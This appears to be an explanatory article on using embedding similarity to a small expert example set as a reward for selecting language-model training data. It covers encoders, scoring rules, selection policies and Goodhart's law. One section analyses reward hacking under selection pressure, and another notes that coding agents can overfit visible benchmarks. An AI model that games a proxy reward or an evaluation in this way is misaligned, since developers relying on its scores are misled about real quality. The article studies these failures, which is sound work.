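# Embedding similarity to a small expert set as a reward for selecting training data

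## What a similarity reward is and how a selection policy uses it

Most developers can get far more text than they want to train a language model on, so they have to select which text to use. The direct way to judge a selection is to train a model on it and test the model, but this takes too much compute to repeat more than a few times. Developers therefore use indirect measures of quality. One of the least compute-intensive is similarity to a small set of examples that experts have written or approved. A neural network converts each candidate text and each expert example into an embedding, which is a point in a shared mathematical space, and candidates closer to the expert examples score higher. A system that learns to select data can use this closeness as its reward.

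Suppose a developer has 100,000 instruction-response pairs, each a request and an answer. Experts have supplied 50 pairs of the kind they want a model to learn from, and the training run has room for 5,000. At a minute per pair, one person would need about ten months of full-time work to read the pool. These sizes are realistic. *DeGMatch* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) starts from 93,733 worked solutions to mathematical problems, describes each target test by 50 reference problems, and keeps 10,000 solutions. However, it uses resemblance only for the first cut, to 30,000, and makes the final choice with a signal that takes more compute.

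The developer wants pairs that are correct and that improve the trained model. The similarity score is an easily computed proxy for this intended quality, and the developer hopes the two rise and fall together.

### From a text to a number

A sentence encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers called its embedding. Texts that the encoder treats as alike get nearby vectors. The modern form goes back to *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019). BERT, a language model of the time, could compare two sentences well, but only by processing them together, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about 50 million passes and 65 hours on one graphics processor. Sentence-BERT encodes each sentence once, on its own. Encoding all 10,000 takes about five seconds, and comparing the vectors then takes a hundredth of a second.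 At those speeds, and with equally short texts, the opening case would need about six and a half hours of pairwise comparison or under a minute of encoding.

An encoder needs to be trained specifically to measure similarity. When Reimers and Gurevych averaged BERT's outputs without this training, the resulting similarities had an average correlation of 0.55 with human ratings across seven test sets, worse than the 0.61 from an older method that averages fixed word vectors. Training on labelled sentence pairs raised the correlation to 0.75.

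Most encoders now get their training from a contrastive loss. *BiXSE* (2025), which proposes a different procedure, calls the usual version, InfoNCE, the de facto paradigm, and *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) still uses it at all three stages of training a new family of encoders. The training data are pairs: a query q and a text d⁺ that belongs with it, the "positive". Other texts serve as "negatives". For one pair the loss is

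loss = −log [ exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, d)/τ) ]

where s is a similarity between embeddings, the sum runs over the positive and all the negatives, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The loss falls as q and d⁺ move together and as q and the negatives move apart. With τ at 0.02, the value in *Giga-Embeddings*, a lead of only 0.1 in similarity gives the positive about 150 times the weight of a negative in that sum. Small gaps can therefore carry a whole ranking, and a similarity of 0.8 from one encoder need not mean what 0.8 means from another.

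What the encoder measures depends on its training pairs. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) proved that as the number of negatives grows, the loss splits into two terms. One is minimized when the members of each positive pair have the same embedding, and the other when all embeddings spread evenly over the sphere. An encoder that fully minimizes the first term discards everything that differs between the members of a pair. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which describes the encoder that Lee and colleagues use, defines a positive as a document relevant to the query. A wrong answer to a question can be just as relevant as a right one, so unless the negatives include wrong answers, the loss does little to separate the two.

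Developers can choose training pairs that teach an encoder to push similar texts apart. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) used sentences that follow from one another as positives and sentences that contradict one another as "hard" negatives, meaning negatives that are difficult to tell from the positive. According to the survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), negatives far from the query in meaning give a weak training signal, and the encoder may then fail to separate a relevant passage from a similar but irrelevant one. Quality scores based on an existing encoder therefore depend partly on the pairs its developers chose.

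The usual similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

In two dimensions, let a reference have the embedding (1, 0) and a candidate (8, 6). The dot product a · b is 8 and the lengths are 1 and 10, so the cosine is 8 / (1 × 10) = 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. A candidate at (0.8, 0.6) has the same cosine, because the cosine doesn't depend on length. A candidate at (0, 1) has a cosine of 0, and one at (−1, 0) has a cosine of −1.

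### Fifty references, one score

With 50 references every candidate has 50 cosines, and the reward has to be a single number. Write e for the candidate's embedding and r₁ to rₘ for those of the reference set. Three simple rules are:

- similarity to the centroid: cos(e, c), where c = (r₁ + … + rₘ)/m
- mean similarity: [cos(e, r₁) + … + cos(e, rₘ)]/m
- maximum similarity: the largest of cos(e, r₁), …, cos(e, rₘ)

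They can disagree completely. Suppose there are two references, a worked algebra problem at (1, 0) and a piece of editing advice at (0, 3). Their centroid is (0.5, 1.5).

| Candidate | Embedding | Centroid | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.82 | **0.70** | 0.80 |
| B | (0.28, 0.96) | **1.00** | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| C | (1, 0) | 0.32 | 0.50 | **1.00** |

Each rule puts a different candidate first. B wins on the centroid rule only because the editing reference has a vector three times as long as the other reference's, which pulls the centroid towards it. Shortening the editing reference to (0, 1) makes the centroid rule also rank A, B, C. Many encoders scale every embedding to length 1. The mean similarity then equals the centroid similarity multiplied by the centroid's length, and since that length is the same for every candidate, the two rules give the same order. In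 practice the choice is between averaging and taking the maximum.

Averaging favours a text that lies between the references, even one that closely resembles none of them. The maximum favours a text that nearly duplicates a single reference, and if the pool holds thousands of texts around that reference, they can crowd out the rest. A common remedy is round-robin selection, which goes through the references in turn and takes the nearest unselected candidate to each until the places are filled. Lee and colleagues compared the three methods when filling 30,000 places, and counted how many of each reference's 1,000 nearest candidates were selected. The lowest count for any of the 50 references was 893 under round-robin, 96 under the maximum rule and 40 under the mean rule. The maximum rule still produced the set with the slightly higher overall similarity to the references (0.522 against 0.519),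 so a developer could not have detected the lost coverage from that score alone. Lee and colleagues did not train models on the three sets, so the comparison does not show how much the lost coverage affects a trained model. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence. It found that round-robin worked best in pilot experiments, and that averaging scores across tasks did worse when one selection had to serve several tasks.

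### Frozen and learned rewards

So far the encoder has been frozen, meaning that its developer finished training it beforehand and the 50 expert examples serve only as points to measure distance from. The reward is therefore stable and takes little compute, but it doesn't account for why the experts chose their examples. If they chose them for careful reasoning and the encoder mostly captures topic, the reward will mostly measure similarity of topic. Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining* that people usually take these encoders off the shelf, built for retrieval or general use. In their tests, simply averaging word-piece vectors, which ignores word order, worked about as well for curating data as far more elaborate encoders.

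The alternative is to learn the reward from the expert set, for example by training the encoder further until it groups texts as the experts would. Reimers and Gurevych tried something close to this with arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, where "similar" meant making the same claim for the same reason. Their base model's similarity scores correlated with human ratings at 0.74 when it was tuned on all three topics, but at 0.51 when it was tuned on two and tested on the third. They had 6,000 labelled pairs, and a similarity measure tuned on only 50 examples would probably generalize less well.

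Another way is to leave the encoder alone and train a classifier on its embeddings to tell expert examples from ordinary ones, using the classifier's output as the score. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The Data-Quality Illusion*, analyse this method as developers use it to filter web text, and show that it computes something other than similarity. An ideal classifier of this kind, trained on equal numbers of each, outputs

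score(x) = p_expert(x) / [p_expert(x) + p_pool(x)]

where the two p's are how probable text x is under each source. The ranking depends only on the ratio between them. Say text X has probability 0.02 under the expert source and 0.04 under the pool, while text Y has 0.01 and 0.001. X is the more typical expert text, but the classifier scores it 0.33 and scores Y 0.91, because Y is rare in the pool. The classifier thus rewards distance from the ordinary as well as closeness to the expert.

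The size of the reference set matters a good deal. The embeddings in that study have 384 dimensions, enough for a linear classifier to generally separate 50 texts from 50 others perfectly, no matter how they are labeled. Perfect separation of 50 expert examples therefore doesn't show that the classifier has learned what makes them good. Nait Saada and colleagues restrain the classifier with a penalty on large weights and use reference sets of about 2,000 to 6 million documents. Findings about learned rewards at that scale may not carry over to a set of 50.

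### Selection as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by rewarding its actions with a number and adjusting it towards those that received higher rewards. In the opening case, the state consists of the pairs selected so far, the pairs still available and the number of places left. Each action selects one more pair, and the reward is that pair's similarity score. The episode ends when 5,000 pairs have been selected.

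Other selection methods fit the same framework. *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning* (Jha, Gupta and Nandi, 2025) first sorts the data into clusters. The state is the set of clusters chosen so far, each action adds a cluster, and the budget is 5% of the data. *RAISE* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2025) chooses a new batch at every training step, and its state includes how far training has progressed and how often each item has been used. Both methods base the reward on a model's measured improvement rather than on similarity.

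With a plain similarity reward, the best policy is to select the 5,000 pairs with the highest scores. Suppose each pair i has a fixed reward rᵢ, whatever else the policy selects, and the total is the sum over the 5,000 selected pairs. If a selection includes pair i but leaves out a pair j with a larger reward, swapping them raises the total by rⱼ − rᵢ, so that selection was not the best. Only selections made up of the 5,000 highest scores allow no such swap. Discounting later rewards, as reinforcement learning often does, changes the best order of picking but not the best set.

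So the best possible policy ranks the 100,000 candidates by similarity and keeps the top 5%. A trained policy can match that selection or fall short of it. Experiments that filter data by similarity, without reinforcement learning, therefore show what the policy would select if its training succeeded completely.

The swapping argument fails when an item's reward depends on which other items are selected. Suppose the developer subtracts half the cosine between every two selected items, to discourage near-copies, and the policy must choose two of three candidates. A scores 0.90, B is a near-copy of A and scores 0.89 (their cosine is 0.98), and C scores 0.70 and has a cosine of 0.2 with both. Taking the top two gives 1.79 − 0.49 = 1.30, while taking A and C gives 1.60 − 0.10 = 1.50. Selecting A makes B worth less than C, so the state (the items already selected) now matters, and no single ranking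 of the pool yields the best selection. Jha and colleagues' reward is of this kind, since what a cluster adds to a model depends on what the model has already trained on. A quota is a milder change. Lv and colleagues take the top few items from each of several clusters, and the swapping argument still holds within each cluster.

If a policy can write or edit text, its choices include every string it can produce, even strings that no person would write. It can, for example, copy a reference, which scores a perfect 1 under the maximum rule. Filtering experiments reveal little about such policies, and the relevant evidence comes from reinforcement learning on generated text.

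### Reward hacking and misjudgement

A similarity score can go wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. The first is misjudgement, where the score is wrong about an item even though nobody has optimised anything. For example, if none of the 50 expert examples concerns geometry, an excellent geometry solution in the pool scores low. Misjudgement is also built into Lee and colleagues' first cut. They encode only the problem statement, so a sound solution and a botched one to the same problem must get the same score.

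A similarity measure can rank a whole pool badly. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, sorted a pool by distance from a target task's examples, cut it into ten bands, and trained the language model Llama 2 7B separately on 500 items from each. Distances computed with an off-the-shelf sentence encoder were only weakly and inconsistently related to the trained model's loss on the target examples. For one of the five tasks, a set of difficult exam questions, the farthest band gave the lowest loss.

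Reward hacking means raising the proxy score while leaving the intended quality unchanged or lowering it. Familiar examples involve systems that produce something, such as a program that games its tests or a text stuffed with phrases that raise its score. A selector produces nothing, but it can have the same effect by searching a pool and picking candidates whose scores overstate their quality. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is a fluent wrong answer laid out exactly like an expert example, and that these all score above every sound pair. A pool of 100,000 contains 100 of them, which make up 2% of the 5,000 selected. A pool of 5.8 million contains 5,800, enough to fill every place. The scoring rule and error rate are the same in both pools, but the larger pool involves more selection pressure, the strength with which the procedure optimises the score, because a much smaller fraction is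 kept.

This also suggests how to tell misjudgement from hacking. A single score can be a misjudgement at any selection pressure, whereas hacking shows up as the pressure rises, when the similarity of the selected set keeps increasing but its real quality stalls or drops.

Ivison and colleagues ran an experiment close to this test. For each of seven tasks, they selected 10,000 items from a pool of 5.8 million and, separately, 10,000 from a 200,000-item sample of that pool. They therefore kept 5% of the sample but under 0.2% of the full pool. Because the full pool contains the sample, the items selected from it should have been at least as close to the references. With GTR-base as the encoder, moving from the sample to the full pool raised the trained models' average score from 42.1 to 46.4. With NV-Embed-v2, which then led the standard ranking of encoders, the average fell from 42.7 to 41.6.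 That fall means little by itself, because the average for random selection balanced across data sources fell by the same amount, from 42.2 to 41.1, though plain random selection hardly changed. Most of the change under both encoders came from one test of open-ended chat, where the GTR models rose from 16.7 to 43.8 and the NV-Embed models fell from 24.0 to 10.9. Both kinds of random selection lost only three or four points on that test, and the NV-Embed models improved slightly on the other six tests taken together. Each figure for the two encoders rests on one training run, and a larger pool offers more good data as well as more texts that an encoder misjudges. Still, selecting a smaller fraction from a larger pool helped with GTR-base and did harm, at least on chat, with NV-Embed-v2, as one would expect if the damage depends on the particular errors an encoder makes and on how many texts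 in the pool happen to trigger them.

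## Selection policies trained on similarity, and on measured training gains

Ivison and colleagues ranked their pool by similarity and did not train a selection policy. Few studies have trained one, and none appears to reward a text selector for similarity to a small, fixed set of expert examples. The closest studies reward similarity to something else, such as a reference answer. Others do not use similarity and instead reward the selector for how much its data improve a model. None of these studies tests directly for reward hacking, which would require tracking both the reward and an independent measure of quality as selection pressure rises.

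### Rewards that use similarity

The closest match is a 2025 student project that trained a policy to select from 85,196 question-answer pairs in Natural Questions, a public collection of search questions with answers. The policy takes the embeddings of a question and its answer and scores the pair. It was trained with soft actor-critic, a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its choices. A program then used the 50 top-scoring pairs as examples to improve the prompt of a question-answering system, rather than to train a language model's weights.

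The reward for each pair has four parts:

reward = λ · cos(question, answer) − α · length + β · diversity + γ · bonus

The Greek letters are weights that the developer sets. The diversity term favours pairs far from those already selected, and the bonus goes to pairs in the top half of the scores. The similarity is between each question and its own answer, with no expert set involved. It does little to separate true answers from false ones, and the score doesn't obviously track how informative a question is. For example, "How many episodes of Dawson's Creek are there" received 0.95, the same as a question about the location of Easter Island.

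With the selected pairs, the system answered 76% of test questions correctly, against 72% with 50 random pairs and 72% with no optimization at all. The test had 50 questions, so the difference is 38 correct answers against 36. For two independent samples of that size, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.76 × 0.24/50 + 0.72 × 0.28/50) ≈ 0.088

or 8.8 percentage points, more than twice the observed gain. Both systems answered the same questions, which can reduce the error. But even if they differed on only two questions, both in the policy's favour, chance alone would produce that result one time in four. The 76% is also the best of four settings tried on those same questions. A setting with a larger diversity bonus (β of 2.0 instead of 1.5) scored 72%, no better than random. The write-up concludes that too much diversity hurts, but this again rests on two questions.

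Muttur (2026), in *SRAS*, trained a policy to choose documents for a question-answering system. For each question the policy scores eight documents, one of which is the source of the answer, and passes the best three to a frozen language model that writes a reply. The training method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. The reward compares the reply with a reference answer:

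reward = 0.6 × relaxed F1 + 0.4 × BERTScore

Relaxed F1 measures how many words the two answers share, ignoring punctuation and very common words. BERTScore compares the embeddings of the answers' individual words by cosine similarity. Embedding similarity is therefore part of the reward, but it applies to the answer a model wrote using the selected documents, and each question has its own reference answer.

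On 300 machine-generated questions, the results were as follows. The last column applies the reward formula to the two averages.

| Selector | Relaxed F1 | BERTScore | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine ranking, no training | 0.160 | 0.855 | 0.438 |
| Policy trained with PPO | 0.147 | 0.846 | 0.427 |
| Selector trained on labelled documents | 0.132 | 0.851 | 0.420 |
| Random | 0.118 | 0.834 | 0.405 |

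Ranking documents by their similarity to the question earned a higher reward than the policy trained to maximize that reward, so the policy is a poor test case for over-optimization. The policy also relied on an initial training phase on labelled documents. Without that phase, its BERTScore was 0.831, slightly below that of random selection.

BERTScore supplies about 80% of the policy's reward, but it varies little between selectors. Going from random selection to cosine ranking raises the reward by 0.033, and about three quarters of that comes from word overlap. Muttur rescales the rewards within each batch to an average of zero, so only differences between them affect training. Judging by these averages, the policy learned mostly from word overlap rather than embeddings.

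Muttur then tested the policy on 250 questions from SQuAD v2, a standard reading-comprehension dataset that includes unanswerable questions. The BERTScore was 0.855, but the relaxed F1 was only 0.045. Because SQuAD answers are short phrases taken from a passage, this gap more likely means that most replies were wrong than that they were correct but worded differently. The BERTScore is also only slightly above the 0.834 that random selection reached in the earlier test. The result shows that a BERTScore of 0.85 is possible even when answers share almost no words with the reference. It does not establish reward hacking, because there is no record of the two measures diverging during training, and word overlap was the larger part of the reward formula.

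The comparison with other selectors on SQuAD is even harder to interpret. Muttur gives BERTScores of 0.096 for random selection and 0.128 for cosine ranking, which would make the policy's earlier score of 0.834 more than six times either one. These scores can hardly be on the same scale. BERTScore has a rescaled version in which unrelated texts score near zero, and mixing the two versions would explain the discrepancy. If so, most of the policy's apparent lead would disappear.

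Two other studies use rewards closer to expert-set similarity, but neither trains a data selector. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) scored responses by embedding similarity to a reference response and tested how well the scores predicted which responses people prefer. Even with OpenAI's strongest embedding model, similarity did significantly worse than POLAR, a model trained to give rewards. POLAR itself predicted preferences poorly until its developers fine-tuned it on a small amount of labelled data, which suggests that some human labels may help more than a better general-purpose encoder. These results show that similarity can misjudge responses, but they don't show what happens when a model is trained to maximize it.

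*Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) trains policies for control tasks from recordings of earlier behaviour. The recordings are of mixed quality and carry no rewards, so the method rewards each recorded step according to how closely its state resembles the states that experts visit. One version also uses this reward to set how strongly the policy imitates each step, which is a soft form of data selection. The paper reports that the resulting policies perform well. But control tasks have their own measure of success, and similarity to expert states may predict that success more reliably than similarity to an expert's topic predicts a text's value as training data.

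### Rewards that measure improvement

A developer can avoid asking what an encoder measures by training a model on the candidate data and rewarding the selector for the result. Jha and colleagues do this with a small stand-in for the model they want to improve. They use embeddings to form the 64 clusters that the policy chooses from and, in some versions, to describe its earlier choices to it, but not to compute the reward. When the policy adds a cluster, they train a model of 600 million parameters on 64 examples from each selected cluster and measure its loss on a validation set. Their formula passes each loss x through f(x) = 5 − 2 ln(2x). The constants cancel when one value is subtracted from another, which leaves

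reward = 2 ln(loss before / loss after)

A fall in loss from 1.0 to 0.9 therefore gives a reward of 0.21, while a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 gives 1.39. The logarithm increases the reward for small gains late in the selection, when the loss is already low.

Jha and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the selected data and tested it on held-out examples of the same task. They tried seven selectors on four datasets: ANLI (whether one sentence follows from another), GooglePlay (the sentiment of app reviews), MetaHate (hate speech) and MMLU (exam questions). The table gives accuracy in percent.

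| Dataset | All data | Random 5% | Worst of seven selectors | Best of seven selectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 64.8 | 54.2 | 35.3 | 57.6 |
| GooglePlay | 68.1 | 58.3 | 56.5 | 68.4 |
| MetaHate | 83.2 | 72.6 | 50.5 | 94.0 |
| MMLU | 49.4 | 40.9 | 41.7 | 45.7 |

The best selectors did well, particularly on MetaHate, where training on a small part of the data beat training on all of it by 10.8 points. But no single selector was best throughout, so a developer would have to know in advance which to use. Jha and colleagues write that all their reinforcement learning policies beat random selection, but in their own figures, five of the seven did worse than random on MetaHate.

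Two of the three results that beat training on all the data came from a selector called CLIMB-Disc, which Jha and colleagues describe as a form of Bayesian search. It fits a model that predicts the reward of a combination of clusters, tries the most promising combinations, and refits the model. The search space is fairly small, because keeping a sixteenth of the data means choosing 4 of 64 clusters, which allows about 635,000 combinations. These two results are therefore good evidence for a reward based on measured improvement, but little evidence for training a sequential policy on it. The third result, 88.0% on MetaHate, came from a sequential policy, a version of PPO that starts with some prior training.

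The choice of reward also mattered. The 68.4% on GooglePlay matches the figure for CLIMB-Disc with a different reward, the small model's accuracy on the validation set. The same configuration reached 65.6% with validation loss as the reward and 64.4% with training loss. Accuracy was the best of the three rewards in four of the six configurations tested on this dataset, though it took much longer to compute. Even validation loss is therefore a proxy that can favour the wrong clusters. The small model also introduces errors. When Jha and colleagues replaced the 600-million-parameter model with one of 125 million, PPO with prior training rose from 73.1% to 88.0% on MetaHate, while PPO without it fell from 60.9% to 45.9%.

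Selecting the data and training on it took less than half as long as training on the full dataset, not counting the search for good settings. The policies did better than random selection with budgets of one sixteenth and one eighth of the data, but with one thirty-second they did no better and took longer. The advantage may have disappeared at the smallest budget because the reward broke down under selection pressure, or because the policy could choose only two of the 64 clusters. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

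Lv and colleagues measure improvement at every step of training. After the model learns from a batch, the selector's reward is the fall in loss on a validation set drawn from the target benchmark. When these rewards are added up over a whole run, the intermediate losses cancel, so the total is the starting loss minus the final loss, apart from a discount on later rewards. The selector can therefore be rewarded for picking a batch that helps only later. The validation sets contain 256 to 299 examples for each benchmark, not vastly more than the 50 references in the opening example, so both approaches depend on a small trusted set. Lv and colleagues use that set to test the model, whereas a similarity reward measures how closely the training data resemble it.

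Their selector produced modest gains. They used Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with responses, and trained for 1% of the update steps that the full dataset would take. Averaged over three benchmarks, the selector beat random selection by 0.8 to 1.3 points on three models, and also beat training on the full dataset. On Tulu3, a higher-quality dataset, 1% of the steps wasn't enough to match training on the full data. With 5%, the selector averaged 62.8 over four benchmarks, against 61.5 for the full data, 59.9 for random selection and 62.0 for LESS, which uses gradients to estimate how each example affects the target task. Most of the lead over random selection came from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, where the selector scored 58.8 against 49.7.

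The 1% refers only to the final training run. Preparing the data takes about 0.4 times as much compute as training on the full dataset, and Lv and colleagues estimate that training the selector for 30 rounds, with 5% of the data each, takes another 1.5 times. The total of 1.9 means the method uses more compute than training on all the data once. Their stated settings include only 20 rounds, and by the same formula, 20 rounds with 1% of the data each would lower the total to 0.6. In either case, similarity scoring takes much less compute, since it needs one pass of an encoder over the pool.

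A selector rewarded on 256 problems could learn to choose data that helps only with those problems. When Lv and colleagues used GSM8K as the target, they checked for this by also testing the trained model on MathQA and the college mathematics part of MMLU, neither of which had contributed to the reward. Their selector still came out ahead. This is good evidence that the gain extended beyond the validation set, although all three tests are mathematical.

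The items selected for GSM8K also show that a training item can be useful without being correct. Lv and colleagues print three of them, which cover inverting a matrix, placing eight queens on a chessboard, and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. None is about the everyday arithmetic of GSM8K, so a score that mostly measures topic might well have passed them over. All three work through a problem in steps, which is presumably why they helped. But the matrix solution gets four of its nine small determinants wrong. For example, it gives −1 for the determinant with rows (3, 1) and (4, −1), when the correct value is −7. A reward for measured improvement can select such an item because the model may benefit from the layout of the steps even when the arithmetic is wrong. If the developer's definition of quality includes correctness, this reward is also a proxy.

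### Agents that curate data by trial and error

Measured results can also guide a selector that hasn't been trained to select data. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the task to coding agents, which are language models that can read files, write programs and run them. The agents had to choose 10,000 examples from 665,000 image-and-text instructions. A fixed procedure trained a vision-language model on each selection and returned the model's scores on eight benchmarks. The agent then revised its program and tried again. Each session had ten rounds, and its result was the best score from any round.

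The base model averaged 28.8 on the eight benchmarks, and training on all 665,000 examples raised this to 37.1. Random selections of 10,000 examples averaged 31.9. Claude Code, the best of the agents, averaged 33.7 over its sessions, 1.8 points above random. Because taking the best of ten attempts raises the score even if the attempts are random, Kang and colleagues also compare the agent with the best of ten random selections, which reached 32.5. This reduces the agent's gain to 1.2 points. When they required the agent to adapt a published method in every round, its average rose to 34.0 and its best session reached 34.9. The winning program kept examples on which the model had a high loss, then removed those with the highest loss as probable noise.

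The scores are noisy enough to affect such comparisons. In one session, an agent based on GPT-5.4 found a mixture that scored 33.3. According to its log, it then reran the same mixture with a different random seed, and the score was 32.4. The drop is about as large as that agent's average lead over the best random selection. An agent that keeps the highest-scoring selections will therefore keep some that were just lucky, which raises the measured score without improving quality.

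Kang and colleagues also ran some established methods on the same task. DSIR, which selects data whose short word sequences resemble those of the target tasks, scored 32.5. LESS, which estimates the data's effect on the model, did better, at 33.6. DSIR doesn't use embeddings, so its result is only a rough guide to how a similarity reward would do. Embedding similarity helped in a separate experiment on pairs of images and captions, where keeping the 30% of pairs whose image and caption had the most similar embeddings raised the trained model's average score to 0.147, from 0.134 with all the pairs. Claude Code reached 0.166. As in the student project, the similarity is between two parts of the same item. A caption's quality depends largely on how closely it matches its image, which helps explain why the filter worked.

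The main weakness of the agents' results is that the principal ones all come from the benchmarks whose scores guided the search. An automatic check blocked selections that substantially overlapped with the benchmark questions, so the agents could not just train on the answers. Kang and colleagues list overfitting to visible evaluations as a failure mode and suggest hidden evaluations as a remedy. The lack of a withheld benchmark matters most for their finding that average scores kept improving as they extended the search from 10 rounds to 50. That improvement could come from better selections or from more chances to get lucky scores on the same eight benchmarks.

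## Theory of selecting by an imperfect score

Anyone who picks the highest of several noisy scores, as Kang and colleagues' agents did, is selecting for luck as well as merit. The kind of error in the scores determines how much luck affects the choice and whether the developer can end up worse off than by choosing at random.

### Ordinary noise

Give each candidate a similarity score S and a quality Q, both measured in standard deviations from the pool's average and both following the normal, bell-shaped curve. If their correlation is r, then

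Q = r · S + noise

where the noise is unrelated to the score and averages zero. The noise cancels out over a large selection, so the mean quality of the selected items is r times their mean score. For a developer who keeps the top fraction p, meaning everything above some threshold t,

mean score = φ(t)/p and mean quality = r · φ(t)/p

where φ(t) is the height of the normal curve at t.

Take r = 0.5. Keeping the top 10% gives a mean score of 1.75 and a mean quality of 0.88. Keeping the top 1% gives 2.67 and 1.33. The score overstates the gain by a factor of two at either cut, and the gap between score and quality widens as the cut tightens. But quality still rises, and in this model it rises at every tighter cut as long as r is positive. A developer who sees quality fall under strict selection therefore needs some explanation other than ordinary noise. (One candidate is that a tighter cut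 on a fixed pool leaves less text to train on, which the model ignores.)

The widening gap is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that collapse when policymakers rely on them. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divide the law into four mechanisms. They call this one regressional, meaning that selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal, and they regard it as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

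It is also the easiest to correct for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests using Bayes' rule, which here means multiplying each score by r to estimate true quality. This corrects the developer's expectations but leaves the same texts selected, because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking. The ranking changes only if some scores are less reliable than others. For example, if the encoder were noisier on very short texts, their scores would need to shrink more, and some of those texts would drop out of the selection.

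### A pool with lookalikes

Now suppose 2% of the pool consists of lookalikes, bad texts that closely resemble the references. Each has a quality of −2, and their scores are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. The other 98% behave as before, with r = 0.5. These numbers are invented, but such texts are easy to imagine. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that any evaluator compresses what people care about into fewer dimensions, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may receive the same score.

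| Share kept | Mean score | Lookalikes among those kept | Mean quality | Mean quality in a pool without lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 4% | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 1.60 | 10% | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 2.08 | 20% | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 2.56 | 40% | −0.11 | 1.03 |
| 1% | 3.43 | 89% | −1.61 | 1.33 |

In the 5% row, the threshold is a score of 1.87, which 3.1% of the ordinary texts and 98.8% of the lookalikes exceed. Ordinary texts make up 98% of the pool and lookalikes 2%, so the selection contains 0.98 × 3.1% ≈ 3.0% of the pool from ordinary texts and 0.02 × 98.8% ≈ 2.0% from lookalikes. The selected ordinary texts have a mean quality of about 1.13 and the lookalikes −2, which gives the whole selection a mean of about −0.1. In the opening case, where 5,000 of 100,000 pairs are selected, nearly 2,000 of those selected would be lookalikes.

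A developer watching only the score would see it improve with each stricter cut, but quality peaks when the developer keeps about 20% of the pool. At 5%, the selection is already slightly worse than the pool's average of −0.04. The score's correlation with quality across the whole pool is still 0.34, so the correlation measured on a random sample can be fairly high even when the score fails badly at a strict cut.

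Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart, meaning that selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the example, the expected quality of a text is 0.50 at a score of 1 and 0.88 at a score of 2, but 0.08 at 2.5 and −1.25 at 3. Someone who checked only texts scoring below 2 would have concluded that higher scores were better. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

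Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways such a region can arise. The proxy may be a simplification that was roughly accurate where people first checked it, or the process that generates the data may differ at the extremes. Lookalikes are closer to the second case, since a different kind of text dominates the top scores. An encoder that has seen little text of some kind is an example of the first. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about evaluators in general, which tend to break down on outputs that were rare in their training data.

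The remaining two mechanisms need someone to act on the texts. In the causal form, an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. Favouring length would then produce longer answers but no better ones. Selection can have a similar problem, because a score based on length would favour long, uninformative texts already in the pool. In the adversarial form, another agent pursues its own goals. A supplier who knew the 50 references could write texts to match them, raising the share of lookalikes above the 2% assumed here.

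### Heavy-tailed error

The lookalikes in the example were added by hand. More generally, whether strict selection fails depends partly on how often very large errors occur. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Incomes and financial returns are roughly heavy-tailed, while a normal distribution has light tails.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as quality plus an error independent of quality, and examines the mean quality of the selected items as the threshold rises without limit. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, mean quality returns to the pool's average. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential, as a normal distribution's is, mean quality rises without limit, provided quality has no upper limit.

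A text can score above 10 because its quality is very high or because its error is very large. If quality is normally distributed, fewer than one text in 10²³ has a quality above 10. If errors above 10 occur once in a thousand texts, almost every text with such a high score got it through error. Because error and quality are independent, those texts are of average quality, and selecting them gains nothing.

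So independent heavy-tailed error can make selection useless, but it doesn't push the selected texts below average in the limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) draws a corresponding distinction between a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing is useless, and a strong one, where it is harmful. The paper studies the correlation between goal and measure as optimization proceeds, and proves that the tail of the discrepancy between them determines which law applies. In the lookalike pool, selection is harmful because the largest errors belong to the worst texts.

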